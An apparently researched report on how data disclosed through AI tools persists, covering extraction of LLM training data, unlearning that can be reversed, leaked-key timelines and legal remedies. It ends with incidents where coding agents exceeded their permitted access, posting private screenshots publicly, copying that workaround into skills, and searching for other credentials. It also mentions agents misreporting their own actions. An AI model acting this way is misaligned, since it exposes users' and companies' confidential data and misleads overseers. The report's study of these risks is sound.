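*I scraped every public LLM chat so you didn't have to* (julian-b.xyz, 2025) describes downloading the archive's list of shared links for six chatbots, including Claude, Grok and Copilot, and then requesting the conversations from the chatbot companies' own sites. This produced 143,142 links with retrievable conversations, and a quick search of the text found access keys. Some of the companies' links had never appeared in Google. The retrieved conversations were still on the original pages, and the archive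 only supplied the addresses.

Grok, xAI's chatbot, had the largest reported exposure. Nolan reported in August 2025 that search engines listed more than 370,000 of its conversations, including medical questions, business details and at least one password. Unlike ChatGPT, Grok did not warn users who pressed its Share button that search engines might find their conversations. Two of the people affected learned that their conversations were public only when journalists contacted them.

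Almost a year later, in July 2026, the same thing happened to Claude. Reddit users found that a particular Google search listed many shared Claude conversations. According to *Think before you link* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, more than 200 reportedly appeared, and Bing, Brave and DuckDuckGo also listed some. The conversations reportedly included CVs, clinical information and keys to cryptocurrency wallets, although nobody has confirmed all of these reports. *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it gives search engines no list of shared conversations and that nobody can guess the links. A search engine can still find a link once somebody posts it on a public page.

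The Google search stopped working within days, but when Nolan checked, many of the pages were still up for anyone who had the address. A user who searched for their own conversation and found nothing could easily have concluded that it was gone. Mishcon de Reya reports that people had already archived and shared copies, and that in mid-August Google still listed some Claude artifacts (small apps and documents that users make with the chatbot).

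### Logs, retention periods and legal holds

An outside service usually stores text that an agent pastes into it, even if the text does not become public. The service may keep copies in the user's history, in logs that engineers use to investigate faults and abuse, and in backups. Each can have its own retention period, after which the service deletes the data. Deleting an item from the history does not necessarily delete it from the logs.

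OpenAI normally erased a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days of the user deleting it. In May 2025, a court in New York ordered the company to keep conversations it would otherwise have erased, in case they contained evidence for a copyright lawsuit that The New York Times and other publishers had brought against it. The order affected users who had relied on the 30-day limit and had no part in the lawsuit. Ars Technica's *ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results* reported that summer that the order covered deleted chats "indefinitely" and that OpenAI had so far failed to overturn it.

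OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to hold what it had already saved under the order. In a separate ruling that November, the court ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The preservation order did not cover business customers with contracts under which OpenAI stored none of their data. For anyone else, a retention period is only what the service intends, and a court can extend it after the agent has pasted the text.

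Stored text can also become easier to read. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the companies that run them may return it to a customer's software only as an encrypted block. Developers who publish an agent's logs can include these blocks because they look like meaningless characters. In August 2026, researchers showed that weaker models could recover the hidden text from such blocks at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The OECD's *Flaw in Major AI APIs Exposes Hidden Reasoning and Sensitive Data*, an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, records that public logs yielded thousands of private items, including passwords. These items were unreadable when the developers posted the logs. A fix by the companies may stop other people from reading the blocks, but it does not affect anyone who has already read them.

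### Memorisation in trained models

A disclosed item that reaches a public web page may also end up in a language model's training data. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and software adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. The weights mostly capture general patterns of language and fact, but the model also learns some passages well enough to reproduce them word for word. Researchers call this memorisation, and they call getting such passages out of the model extraction.

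Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). They had the model generate a large amount of text and selected 1,800 passages that looked memorised, for instance because the model could predict them unusually well. They checked these against the training data and found that 604 were copies. One contained a person's name, email address, telephone number and postal address.

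Safety training discourages later models from reproducing their training data, but it has not always been enough. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it began producing other text, some of it from the training data. They collected more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data for about $200.

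Models never reproduce most of their training text word for word, but repeated passages are much more likely to come out. Nikhil Kandpal, Eric Wallace and Colin Raffel found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks* (2022) that models generated a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. A key pasted into thousands of web pages is therefore at much greater risk than a sentence from one leaked email. The sentence could still come out, since some of the passages that Carlini's team extracted came from a single document.

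Deleting the original page, or even the training file, does not change a model that has already trained on it. If a teacher calculates that 30 pupils averaged 62 on a test and then shreds one pupil's paper, the average is still 62. To take that pupil out, the teacher has to recalculate the average from the other 29 scores, or subtract the missing score if somebody remembers it. Nobody has an equally exact shortcut for a large neural network, because each passage changes the weights slightly, which alters the effect of every passage that follows. The only certain way to remove a passage's influence is to train the model again without it, which can cost many millions of dollars. If the developer has published the weights, people will also have downloaded the old model and can keep using it.

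### Can a model unlearn?

Machine unlearning is meant to remove information from a model without retraining it from scratch. The developer trains the finished model a little more to make it worse at producing the unwanted text while keeping its other abilities. Afterwards, the model usually fails to produce the text when asked for it directly. Researchers have since tested whether this removes the information or only stops the model from showing it.

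Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They made models unlearn a set of facts, such as the years in which various events took place, then retrained each model on some of the facts and tested it on the rest. Knowing the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so a model that had lost the information should have done no better than guessing. But for facts learned in their original training, the models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. The answers must therefore still have been in the weights.

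Models can also reproduce whole passages they were made to unlearn. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Shengyuan Hu, Yiwei Fu and colleagues (2025) took a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books and trained it on general encyclopedia-style information about the series. The model then reproduced memorised text from the books word for word. This matters for leaks because the retraining required only related material, not a copy of the forgotten text.

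Unlearning can even fail by accident. People who run models on smaller computers often save memory by rounding the weights, which is called quantisation. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhiwei Zhang, Fali Wang and colleagues tested its effect on models that had unlearned news articles and books. With unlearning methods that tried to protect the model's other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget before rounding, and 83% after it. The likely reason is that these methods change each weight very little. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.49, rounding to one decimal place makes both values 0.5, and the change is lost.

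Some unlearning methods are harder to undo. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Bruce Lee, Addie Foote and colleagues made a model unlearn unwanted data, then damaged a copy of it with random noise and trained the copy to imitate the first model's answers. The copy learned the first model's behavior but not the unwanted knowledge that remained hidden in it. In tests on language and arithmetic, the copy resisted retraining about as well as a model that had never seen the unwanted data. The method also needed 60% to 80% of the computing power of training from scratch, which is a lot of computation to remove one customer's address.

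Leaving the data out of training has worked well. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models then withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) on the subject. The experiment concerned a broad field of knowledge rather than a single leaked document, and a developer can filter out a leak only if somebody notices it before training begins.

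A company that runs its own model can more easily block answers containing the leaked text. Blocking does not change the weights, and it works only as long as users have to go through the company. It does not stop someone who has downloaded the weights from getting the text.

### Copies that nobody can count

The published figures are minimums, because all of these researchers counted only copies they could reach. The person who collected nearly 100,000 ChatGPT conversations still had them after Google dropped the pages, and the public knows about that collection because 404 Media examined it. The person who runs julian-b.xyz also kept a set and plans to search it for particular companies. Someone who gathered the same pages to find passwords would have had no reason to tell a journalist. People who hold a forwarded email, a clone on a laptop from a former job or a photograph of a screen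 would have no reason to report it either.

These studies may also make survival look more common than it is. Brizinov searched a log of commits that developers had removed, and Lasso searched for repositories that Bing might have saved. None of the studies took a random sample of disclosures and checked whether each one left a copy. A file that was public for one minute on an obscure site may well have left none. Its owner has no good way of finding out, because server logs, if they still exist, can record downloads but not whether anyone kept the file.

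## Measured remedies: takedown, delisting and key rotation

Key rotation disables even the copies of a leaked key that its owner cannot find, because the service checks the key each time someone uses it. A cloud service such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) refuses any key that the owner has cancelled. People can read a leaked document without any such check, so its owner has to rely on takedown and delisting, which need other people's cooperation.

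### How quickly strangers try a leaked key

Key rotation prevents harm only if the owner cancels the key before someone else uses it. Researchers measure how much time the owner has by planting decoy keys. They create a working key to an account that holds nothing of value, publish it where a developer might expose one by accident, and record every attempt to use it.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, deliberately exposed AWS keys on GitHub in 2023. The researchers deleted each key from the latest version of the code and left it only in an earlier commit. *CloudKeys in the Air* reports that attackers still found and used the keys within five minutes. GitHub had already recognised the keys and alerted AWS, which restricted them within two minutes. Unit 42 concluded that this restriction, which AWS calls a quarantine, would have stopped the attack. The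 researchers then lifted the quarantine to see what the attackers wanted. The attackers' software made more than 400 requests in seven minutes and started large rented computers to mine a cryptocurrency at the account holder's expense.

Other tests found similar speeds. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* describes a Cybenari test in which someone used a key from GitHub after 127 seconds. In an older test, Comparitech's *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute*, the first abuse came after one minute. CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) put decoy keys on exposed AI servers and found that intruders usually tried them within 90 seconds of collecting them, not counting the time before an intruder arrived.

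How quickly and how often people try a leaked key depends heavily on the site hosting it. Truffle Security published decoy keys on three code hosting sites. The one on GitHub received 43 attempts in the first hour and the one on GitLab received two, while nobody tried the one on Bitbucket in 48 hours. GitHub publishes a live feed of new commits, which makes it easy to watch. Three repositories are a small sample, but a diary from the SANS Internet Storm Center, a volunteer group that monitors attacks, also describes keys tested within minutes on GitHub and only days later elsewhere.

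Many of these early visitors may be harmless. Codatus, a start-up building a tool that warns developers when a repository's settings change, put a working AWS key in each of 75 private repositories and made each one public for between 60 seconds and 12 hours. According to Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026), the first use came after 6 minutes, and most first visits came at around 8 minutes. Outsiders used the keys 139 times, but 134 of those uses only checked that the key worked. The other five came from a single computer that listed the account's machines and databases. Someone who only checks a key may be a security researcher or a criminal who plans to sell it.

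Making a repository private again did not help once somebody had copied the key, and 38 of the 139 uses came after the repository was made private. Nobody used a key from the 15 repositories that were public for only 60 seconds, but 15 trials are too few to rule out a risk of up to about 18%.

### How slowly owners cancel it

Kroll's *Credentials on Code Repositories* describes the first large study of leaked keys, published in 2019 by a team at North Carolina State University. The team examined billions of files over six months and found leaks in more than 100,000 repositories, with thousands of new secrets leaked each day.

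The newest large count comes from GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting leaked secrets and benefits commercially from alarming figures. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34% more than the year before. In January 2026 the company retested keys it had confirmed as working in 2022, and over 64% still worked. GitGuardian gives higher shares for later leaks, at 66% for 2023, 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025.

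The total of 28.65 million is much less certain than the retest. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), a paper on how agents handle keys, cautions that GitGuardian's count for the previous year was a vendor's measurement, not a census. The total depends on what the software recognises as a secret, and a recognised secret may never have worked. The 64% covers only keys that GitGuardian had seen working, although some headings in its report apply the figure to all secrets leaked in 2022.

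Commits that developers marked as co-written by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made up 0.4% of the public commits that GitGuardian scanned in 2025 but 0.9% of the leaks it found. Their leak rate peaked in August and had fallen to about the human level by December.

Truffle Security, another vendor, found an even higher survival rate for AWS keys. Its *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) reports that 88% of 10,616 keys leaked since 2022 still worked when retested. Half of the working keys whose age the researchers could check were more than five years old. Many seem to belong to abandoned experiments, since the median account whose bill the researchers could read had spent three cents in July 2026. Owners who have forgotten an account have no reason to cancel its keys. But 768 of the keys gave full control of a company's account. eSecurity Planet's *Thousands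 of Leaked AWS Access Keys Are Still Active* (2026) notes that the research does not establish that attackers had used any of them.

University researchers with no product to sell also found that owners were slow to cancel exposed keys. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about 10 million websites and found 1,748 working keys, which had been public for an average of 12 months. They emailed the owners and checked the sites every day. After two weeks, about half of the exposed keys had disappeared from the sites, but owners had cancelled only about 26% of the working ones. Five months later, more keys had been cancelled, but the number visible on the sites had risen from 706 to 1,019, probably because developers had put some back by accident.

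Many developers seem to think deleting a key from a page is enough. Truffle Security's *Most publicly leaked keys are never revoked* followed 10,000 working keys on GitHub for 31 days, after which 74% still worked. More than half of the keys that developers had removed from GitHub were still valid. Other owners know they should cancel a key but are afraid to. GitGuardian explains that the same key may be in build systems, other repositories and a supplier's software, and cancelling it could break all of them. The developer who leaked it may not even have permission to cancel it.

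### From leak to cancellation

The times below come from different studies of different keys, so no single key has this history.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds after the leak | Software that the owner installed in advance cancels a GitHub key | Truffle Security |
| 1 to 2 minutes | First use in the fastest decoy tests | Comparitech, ThreatDown |
| Within 2 minutes | AWS restricts the key, in the 2023 test | Unit 42 |
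| 6 to 8 minutes | First visitors try the key, in the 2026 test | Codatus |
| 4.5 to 9 hours | AWS restricts the key, in the 2026 test | Codatus |
| 2 weeks after a warning | Owners have cancelled 26% of working keys found on websites | Demir and colleagues |
| 6 months after a warning | Owners have cancelled 19% of working keys found on GitLab and Bitbucket | Truffle Security |
| 3 to 4 years after the leak | 36% of keys confirmed as working in 2022 no longer work | GitGuardian |

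AWS took two minutes to respond to an exposed key in the Unit 42 test and several hours in the Codatus test. Unit 42 added keys to repositories that were already public, whereas Codatus made private repositories public. GitHub may scan these at different speeds, but neither study tested that explanation. In the Codatus test, an owner who relied on AWS would have left the key fully usable for hours after the first visitors arrived.

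Quarantining a key also does not cancel it. The quarantine blocks some actions, such as starting new computers, but the key still works for others. The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* warns that an attacker could do serious damage with the remaining actions. Of the working AWS keys that Truffle Security retested, 929 were quarantined. AWS had flagged 112 of those at least three years earlier, and their owners had still not cancelled them.

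### What a new key does not repair

Replacing a key does not recover anything that someone copied before the owner cancelled the old one. Codatus points out that this includes any code stored beside the key. *Using honeybuckets to characterize cloud storage scanning in the wild* (APNIC, 2024), a study of decoy storage folders, reports that people with malicious intent opened sensitive files and worked out what they meant.

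An intruder may also have created new credentials. A key with administrator rights can usually add users to the account and issue keys to them, and those keys keep working after the owner cancels the leaked one. Truffle Security could read the permissions of 1,157 AWS users with leaked keys, and 976 of them were administrators, though administrators' permissions were also more likely to be readable. The owner therefore has to search the account for every user and key created since the leak. Some services also issue temporary passes that remain valid until they expire, even if the owner cancels the key used to obtain them.

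One key can also open other systems. Demir and colleagues found 119 working GitHub keys that gave access to 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private. Private repositories often contain more passwords, which the owner also has to replace. Twenty of the keys allowed the holder to publish software packages. Any harmful update an attacker published with one of these would have stayed on customers' machines after the owner cancelled the key.

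Owners don't always know what their keys can do. One of the exposed keys belonged to a developer of software for radio transmitters, which manufacturers use in drones and toys. The developer first told the researchers that the key could only read public code, then checked and found that it gave full access. The developer cancelled the key and found no sign of tampering in the code's history.

### When rotation prevents nearly all the harm

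If nobody used the key before the owner cancelled it, there are no stolen files or extra users to deal with. Suppose an agent pastes a key into a public bug report. The key can only upload images to one folder, and the owner cancels it a minute later. The service's log shows no use by anyone else, so the owner just issues a new key, and dealing with the leak takes a few minutes in all.

Automatic cancellation makes it more likely that a leaked key is cancelled before an outsider uses it. Truffle Security set up a program that scans each new commit on GitHub and cancels any working GitHub key it finds. The program took 12 seconds, faster than any outsider in the company's decoy tests. It can do this because GitHub lets software cancel its keys, which not every service does.

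Short lifetimes also help, but a stranger may still use a leaked key before it expires. Suppose an agent's keys last 15 minutes and one leaks at a random moment in its life. If a stranger tries it 8 minutes later, there is a 53% chance (8 in 15) that it has already expired. For keys that last an hour, the chance is only 13%. Short-lived keys therefore also need narrow permissions, to limit what a stranger can do with one that still works. *What Happened When One of My AWS Keys Was Leaked* (2019) describes a leak with both protections. A programmer teaching a workshop gave the participants temporary keys with restricted permissions, on an account used only for workshops. One participant published a key on GitHub, and AWS phoned within minutes.

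Rotation can prevent nearly all of the harm under these conditions:

- The key expires, or someone cancels it, before anyone else uses it, and the service keeps a log good enough to confirm this.
- The service refuses the key immediately, along with any temporary passes that came from it.
- The key could not have created other credentials or read confidential data, in case the log missed something.
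- The key was the only confidential item in the leak. In the diagnostic file sent to a software vendor, a new key did nothing about the customer's illness or the merger date.

### Copyright notices and the Claude Code leak

The owner of a leaked document often has to rely on copyright. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, a copyright owner can send a website a notice identifying a copy. The site has to remove the copy promptly to keep its legal protection against claims over what its users post. No judge reviews the notice first. The user who posted the copy can object, and the site then restores it unless the copyright owner sues.

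Copyright covers the wording of a document but not the facts in it. A company can use copyright to get a copied memo about a merger taken down, but not to stop someone from writing that the merger is happening.

Key rotation could not remedy Anthropic's source code leak in 2026. On 31 March, the company released a version of Claude Code that accidentally included a debugging file of about 60 megabytes. *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (Axios, 2026) reports that the file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage containing the program's full source code, nearly 2,000 files. Anthropic blamed human error and said the leak exposed no customer data or credentials, so there were no keys to cancel. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the tool's code had also leaked in February 2025.

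Trend Micro reports that people had copied the code to thousands of GitHub repositories within hours. Anthropic withdrew the faulty version and sent GitHub a takedown notice that evening. Ars Technica's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks* reports that the notice named one repository and nearly 100 of its forks. GitHub extended it to a network of about 8,100 repositories because Anthropic had alleged that all or most of the forks infringed to the same extent. Some accounts, including *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026), describe 8,100 notices instead. GitHub had also extended an earlier Anthropic notice, in March 2025, and disabled a network of 438 repositories. GitHub's published copy of that notice (2025) gives the same reason for the extension and mentions that the network had more than 100 repositories.

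Many of the 8,100 repositories held no leaked code. Their owners had copied Anthropic's official public repository, which the company shares so that people can report bugs and suggest fixes. Within hours, Anthropic narrowed the takedown request to one repository and 96 forks, and GitHub restored the rest.

The takedown was quick, and GitHub disabled the named copies within about a day of the leak. But it could not remove copies that people had already downloaded, and it did not stop rewrites. Jenkins describes how a developer, Sigrid Jin, used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to rewrite the core of Claude Code in another programming language overnight. According to a report on Slashdot, the purpose was to keep the information available without risking a takedown. The rewrite, called Claw-Code, received about 100,000 bookmarks on GitHub and was still there at the end of April.

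Whether Claw-Code infringes Anthropic's copyright is unsettled. Jenkins adds that Anthropic may not own copyright in all of the original. Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of Claude Code, and US courts do not recognise copyright in works that an AI produces without a human author. Anthropic could argue that its engineers used Claude as a tool and made the creative choices themselves. If an agent writes a report with little human input and then leaks it, the agent's owner could have the same difficulty claiming copyright.

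### Erasure, delisting and the 48-hour rule

People in Europe can seek erasure of their personal data without relying on copyright. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a person require an organisation to erase their data in certain cases, for example if the organisation has no lawful reason to hold it. If the organisation has made the data public, it must also take reasonable steps to tell others who are processing the data that the person wants copies and links erased. Under Article 19, the organisation must tell each recipient to whom it sent the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and it must identify those recipients if the person asks. A company can do this only if it knows where its agent sent the data, so it needs a record of the agent's messages.

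These duties have gaps. An organisation normally has a month to respond, and it can refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim or if freedom of expression outweighs the request. The GDPR does not apply to someone who keeps a copy for purely personal purposes, and it does not protect business secrets.

In 2014 the EU's highest court ruled that people can ask search engines such as Google to drop a page from the results for their name if the information is, for example, out of date or no longer relevant. A search for other words can still find the page. In 2019 the court ruled that EU law does not require Google to remove the result from its versions for countries outside the EU. Delisting can still help a great deal when the likely reader is an employer or neighbour who types in a name. It makes little difference to someone who already has the page's address or looks in a web archive.

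US federal law has no general right like Article 17, but the TAKE IT DOWN Act sets a much shorter deadline for removing intimate images, including AI-generated ones, shared without the consent of the person shown. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image and any identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, as Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect* (2026) explains. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the rule, and its *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) warns of penalties of $53,088 per violation. The day after the rule took effect, the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen companies.

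The 48 hours start when the person makes the request, so an image can circulate for weeks if they do not know about it. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) notes that a platform need only make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies, and that nobody yet knows what efforts are reasonable. A cropped or edited version may not count as identical. The Act would help if an agent shared someone's private photographs by mistake, but would not apply to a leaked medical record or contract.

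### When a removal request draws attention

A request to remove something can draw attention to it by suggesting that it is worth finding. This is called the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, who sued in 2003 over an aerial photograph of her house in an online collection of coastline pictures. The photograph had six downloads before the lawsuit, two of them by her lawyers. Over the next month, more than 420,000 people visited the site.

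Takedown notices carry a similar risk because some sites publish them. GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* confirms that the company posts the notices it receives in a public repository. A notice has to identify the copies, so anyone can see which ones the owner wanted removed.

In the Claude Code case, people reacted before they had seen a notice. According to Jenkins, the overnight rewrite happened because developers expected Anthropic to demand removal. But the leak was already in the news, and nobody can tell how many of Claw-Code's 100,000 bookmarks came from interest in the code and how many from annoyance at the takedown.

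An owner can reduce the risk by starting quietly. If an agent has published a confidential note that only a few people have seen, deleting it and privately asking those people to delete their copies attracts less attention than a legal notice. If strangers are already copying the note, less secrecy is left to protect, and a legal notice makes more sense.

### Access revocation, expiry and self-deleting data

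Withdrawing access to a shared file works best if the recipient has not opened it. The service's log may show whether they have, but it will not show whether someone photographed the screen.

An expiring link suits an agent that works unsupervised, because it stops working at a time set in advance, even if nobody notices that the agent shared a file by mistake. A link that lasts a day keeps a stranger from using it to open the file a year later, but it does not stop a recipient from saving the file on the first day.

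In 2009, Roxana Geambasu and colleagues at the University of Washington presented Vanish, an attempt to make every copy of a message expire, including copies the sender did not know about. Vanish encrypted the message, divided the key into pieces and scattered them among about a million computers in a public file-sharing network. Those computers routinely deleted stored items after about eight hours. Once enough pieces had been deleted, nobody could reassemble the key, and every copy of the encrypted message became unreadable.

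Scott Wolchok and colleagues broke Vanish within a year. They joined the network posing as many separate computers, so other machines passed them stored items, which they saved before the items expired. Someone who did this continuously could recover the keys to more than 99% of Vanish messages, at about a hundredth of the cost its designers had estimated. Storing the pieces somewhere better could prevent this attack, but the recipient must be able to read the message before it expires, and can copy the text then. The designers accepted this and intended Vanish for people who trusted each other not to keep copies.

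### Sending documents back

Lawyers have unusually strong rules on returning documents, because each side in a lawsuit may hand the other thousands of files and occasionally includes a confidential one. In US federal civil cases, a party that has done this can notify the recipient that the document is privileged, meaning the law protects it from disclosure. The recipient must then promptly return it, destroy it or set it aside, and must not use it until the court rules on the claim. A recipient that has already passed it on must take reasonable steps to get it back.

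These rules work because a judge can punish a party that ignores them. Most people who receive a misdirected email are not in a lawsuit with the sender. A footer telling them to delete the email usually has little legal force, because they never agreed to do so. The sender may be able to get a court order if the information is clearly confidential, but that takes time and money, and the sender must know who received the email.

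Even in a lawsuit, confidential documents can be returned too late to prevent harm. In a 2007 California Supreme Court case, a lawyer had obtained the other side's confidential strategy notes by accident, studied them and used them to question witnesses. Returning the notes would not have undone the harm, and the court upheld an order removing the lawyer's whole team from the case.

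## Incidents: what deployed agents have disclosed

Most remedies start only after someone notices the disclosure. In a large 2026 case, a manufacturer learned from outsiders that an AI agent had put billing records on a public web page.

### PixelLeak

*PixelLeak*, a report published by the security company Glow on 29 September 2026, describes more than 13,000 internal images that AI coding agents posted in over 900 public GitHub repositories. The images came from developers at 343 organisations (Corvin, 2026, *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*). Glow did not name the organisations, but they include one of the world's largest technology companies, a leading AI developer and a Fortune 500 travel company.

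In each case that Glow examined, a developer had asked an agent to show that a change to a program's appearance worked, so that colleagues could compare the screen before and after. People can add images to a pull request in a web browser, but coding agents usually work by typing commands, and GitHub's command-line tool could add only text until 1 September. Developers had been asking GitHub to change this since 2020, according to The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* (2026). Screenshots saved in the project's private repository appeared to reviewers as broken images, so the agents put them in separate public repositories, where anyone could open them.

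A developer at the manufacturer, which has more than 100,000 employees, asked an agent to confirm that a repair to an internal billing screen worked. To show the result, the agent created a public repository under the developer's own GitHub username and uploaded its screenshots, which contained a utility company's billing records. The screenshots were still public when Glow got in touch.

Glow tried a similar task in its laboratory, using Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 5 model. The agent had to change the colour of a header in a private copy of Minesweeper and show the result. It created a new public repository for the two screenshots. In its recorded reasoning, it noted that GitHub fetches the images for a pull request anonymously and so cannot display private ones. If that is right, a stranger could also download any image that GitHub could display this way. The agent could have left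 the screenshots on the developer's computer and asked the developer to add them through the browser.

The test involved one agent doing one task. The agent was also trying to keep everything except one web page out of the project's repository, which gave it another reason to store the pictures elsewhere. The test shows that an agent can find the workaround without an attacker or an instruction to publish anything, but it does not show how often agents do so. The agents in the real cases ran on several AI models, which Glow has not named.

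Some agents used gitshot, a small open-source program that a person had built to put screenshots online for reviewers. Developers at about a third of the affected organisations used it. In several large organisations, the agent found gitshot and used it to get round GitHub's limitation. More than 100 public accounts leaked internal work through gitshot. One account, at a financial services firm, showed the screen for withdrawing a named client's dollars and two recordings of someone moving through the firm's payment system.

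The workaround also spread between agents. In early July, several engineers' agents at one software company began posting review screenshots on public pages. Within a week, over a dozen agents had written the method into a skill, a file of instructions that an agent loads and follows, for use on every development task. They then uploaded more than a thousand screenshots and recordings, with written summaries of features that were weeks or months from release. Glow sent its first notices on 9 September, about two months after these agents started. By then GitHub's command-line tool could attach images, but an agent with a saved skill may keep using the old method until someone edits the file.

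### What the companies missed and what they could repair

The images were in places that company security teams do not usually check. In 93% of cases, they were in a repository under an employee's own username, outside the company's GitHub organisation, the shared account that holds its projects. The agent at the manufacturer ran on the employee's laptop, so the security team did not see it create the repository. A scanner that searches text for passwords would miss a password in a picture. Some images were attached to a release (a packaged version of a program) and did not appear in the repository's list of files.

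Glow advises companies to start by checking the personal accounts of people who have contributed to their private repositories, including former employees. A company that finds something should remove it everywhere, ask anyone with a copy to delete it, and replace any credentials legible in the images.

Each of these steps has limits. The company does not control an employee's personal account, so it needs the employee to delete the repository. If the employee has left and does not reply, the company may have to send GitHub a takedown notice. Even after deletion, GitHub can keep the repository's commits if somebody has forked it. New passwords do not make the utility's billing records private again. The unreleased features stop being secret once the company releases them, but a competitor who saw them in July has had weeks to respond.

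Preventing these leaks is easier than removing the copies. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, quotes Glow's advice that companies set their agents not to work unattended, and that the security team, rather than each developer, control this setting. That would prevent some leaks, if the person watching reads the command and notices that the new repository is public.

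### Anthropic's incident log

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several entries from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. In one, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to a shared internal compute cluster. The token stayed inside the company, but anyone who could read that part of the cluster could have copied it and acted on GitHub as the engineer. How serious the disclosure was depends on how many people had that access, which Anthropic does not report. The engineer could have ended the exposure by cancelling the token, as long as nobody had used it first.

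In an example that Anthropic adapted from the log, an agent wrote a command to share a script for debugging by posting it as a GitHub Gist. Gists are web pages for sharing short pieces of code, and anyone with the address can open even an unlisted one. Anthropic's newer approval system, a classifier that checks each action before it runs, is designed to block such a command because the user may consider the script confidential.

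In another adapted example, an agent met a login error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching configuration files and environment variables for other access tokens. Environment variables are settings that a computer passes to the programs it runs, and developers often keep passwords in them. The example ends before any disclosure, but a token found this way might have belonged to a different task and given the agent access to data that the user never meant it to touch.

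Anthropic describes the token upload as overeager behaviour, meaning that the agent was trying to help but did more than the user intended. It says this is hard to catch because there is no hostile reasoning to find and the action looks like sensible problem-solving. Anthropic does not say how long the two disclosures took to discover or what anyone did afterwards. It sells both the agent and the approval system, so it has an interest in presenting the problem as manageable, though it is also admitting faults in its own product.

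### The missing configuration file

In a case from November 2026, a search like the one in Anthropic's log ended in a leak. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It instead collected all of the computer's environment variables and exposed passwords that still worked. It read entire configuration files repeatedly across 10 sessions, and the leaked items included passwords for live systems and access tokens for human-resources software.

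An agent can disclose a file just by reading it. Most agents use a model that runs on another company's computers, and the software sends the model whatever the agent opens. Roleke, a programmer, measured this by placing realistic fake secrets in six software projects and recording every message that the coding agents sent to OpenAI or Anthropic. When asked to look around the code and help with setup, every agent sent at least one secret from each project on every run. The request more or less invited the agents to open configuration files, so the result does not apply to all coding work. The secrets also went to a company that the user had chosen to deal with, but a developer who asks for help with setup may not expect to send that company a database password.

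Udinmwen blames a lack of institutional memory, saying that agents ignore past warnings. An agent often starts a new session with no record of the last one, so a correction on Monday may have no effect on Tuesday. At the software company in the PixelLeak case, memory itself caused the repetition, because the saved skill turned one bad decision into a routine. Whether memory helps depends on whether somebody reviews what the agent saves.

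The assistant reportedly confessed to leaking the secrets. Without a log of what left the computer, the confession is weak evidence, because agents can be wrong about their own actions, as Replit's agent was when it ruled out a rollback. TechRadar tagged its story with the name of NordLayer's product AI Scout, so the vendor may have supplied the case. A month earlier, Udinmwen (2026) had reported in *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* that AI Scout lets companies monitor their employees' AI tools and prompts.

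The company could replace every password and token in this leak, but that would not take back any employee records someone had already used them to read.

### An agent that published on its own initiative

Olejnik's *When your AI agent publishes internal data* describes a disclosure that met no technical obstacle. ClawdINT is an open website where AI agents research current events and publish their assessments. One of these agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software for running a personal agent, and apparently had access to a cybersecurity firm's internal platform for intelligence about attackers. The agent found relevant material there, wrote a well-structured assessment and published it on ClawdINT, correctly naming the source.

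The agent did good work by the usual standards of research. It had permission to read the internal platform and publish on the website, and apparently had not been told to keep the platform's material off the site. Naming the source probably made the leak easier to notice, but it also revealed whose confidential intelligence had been published.

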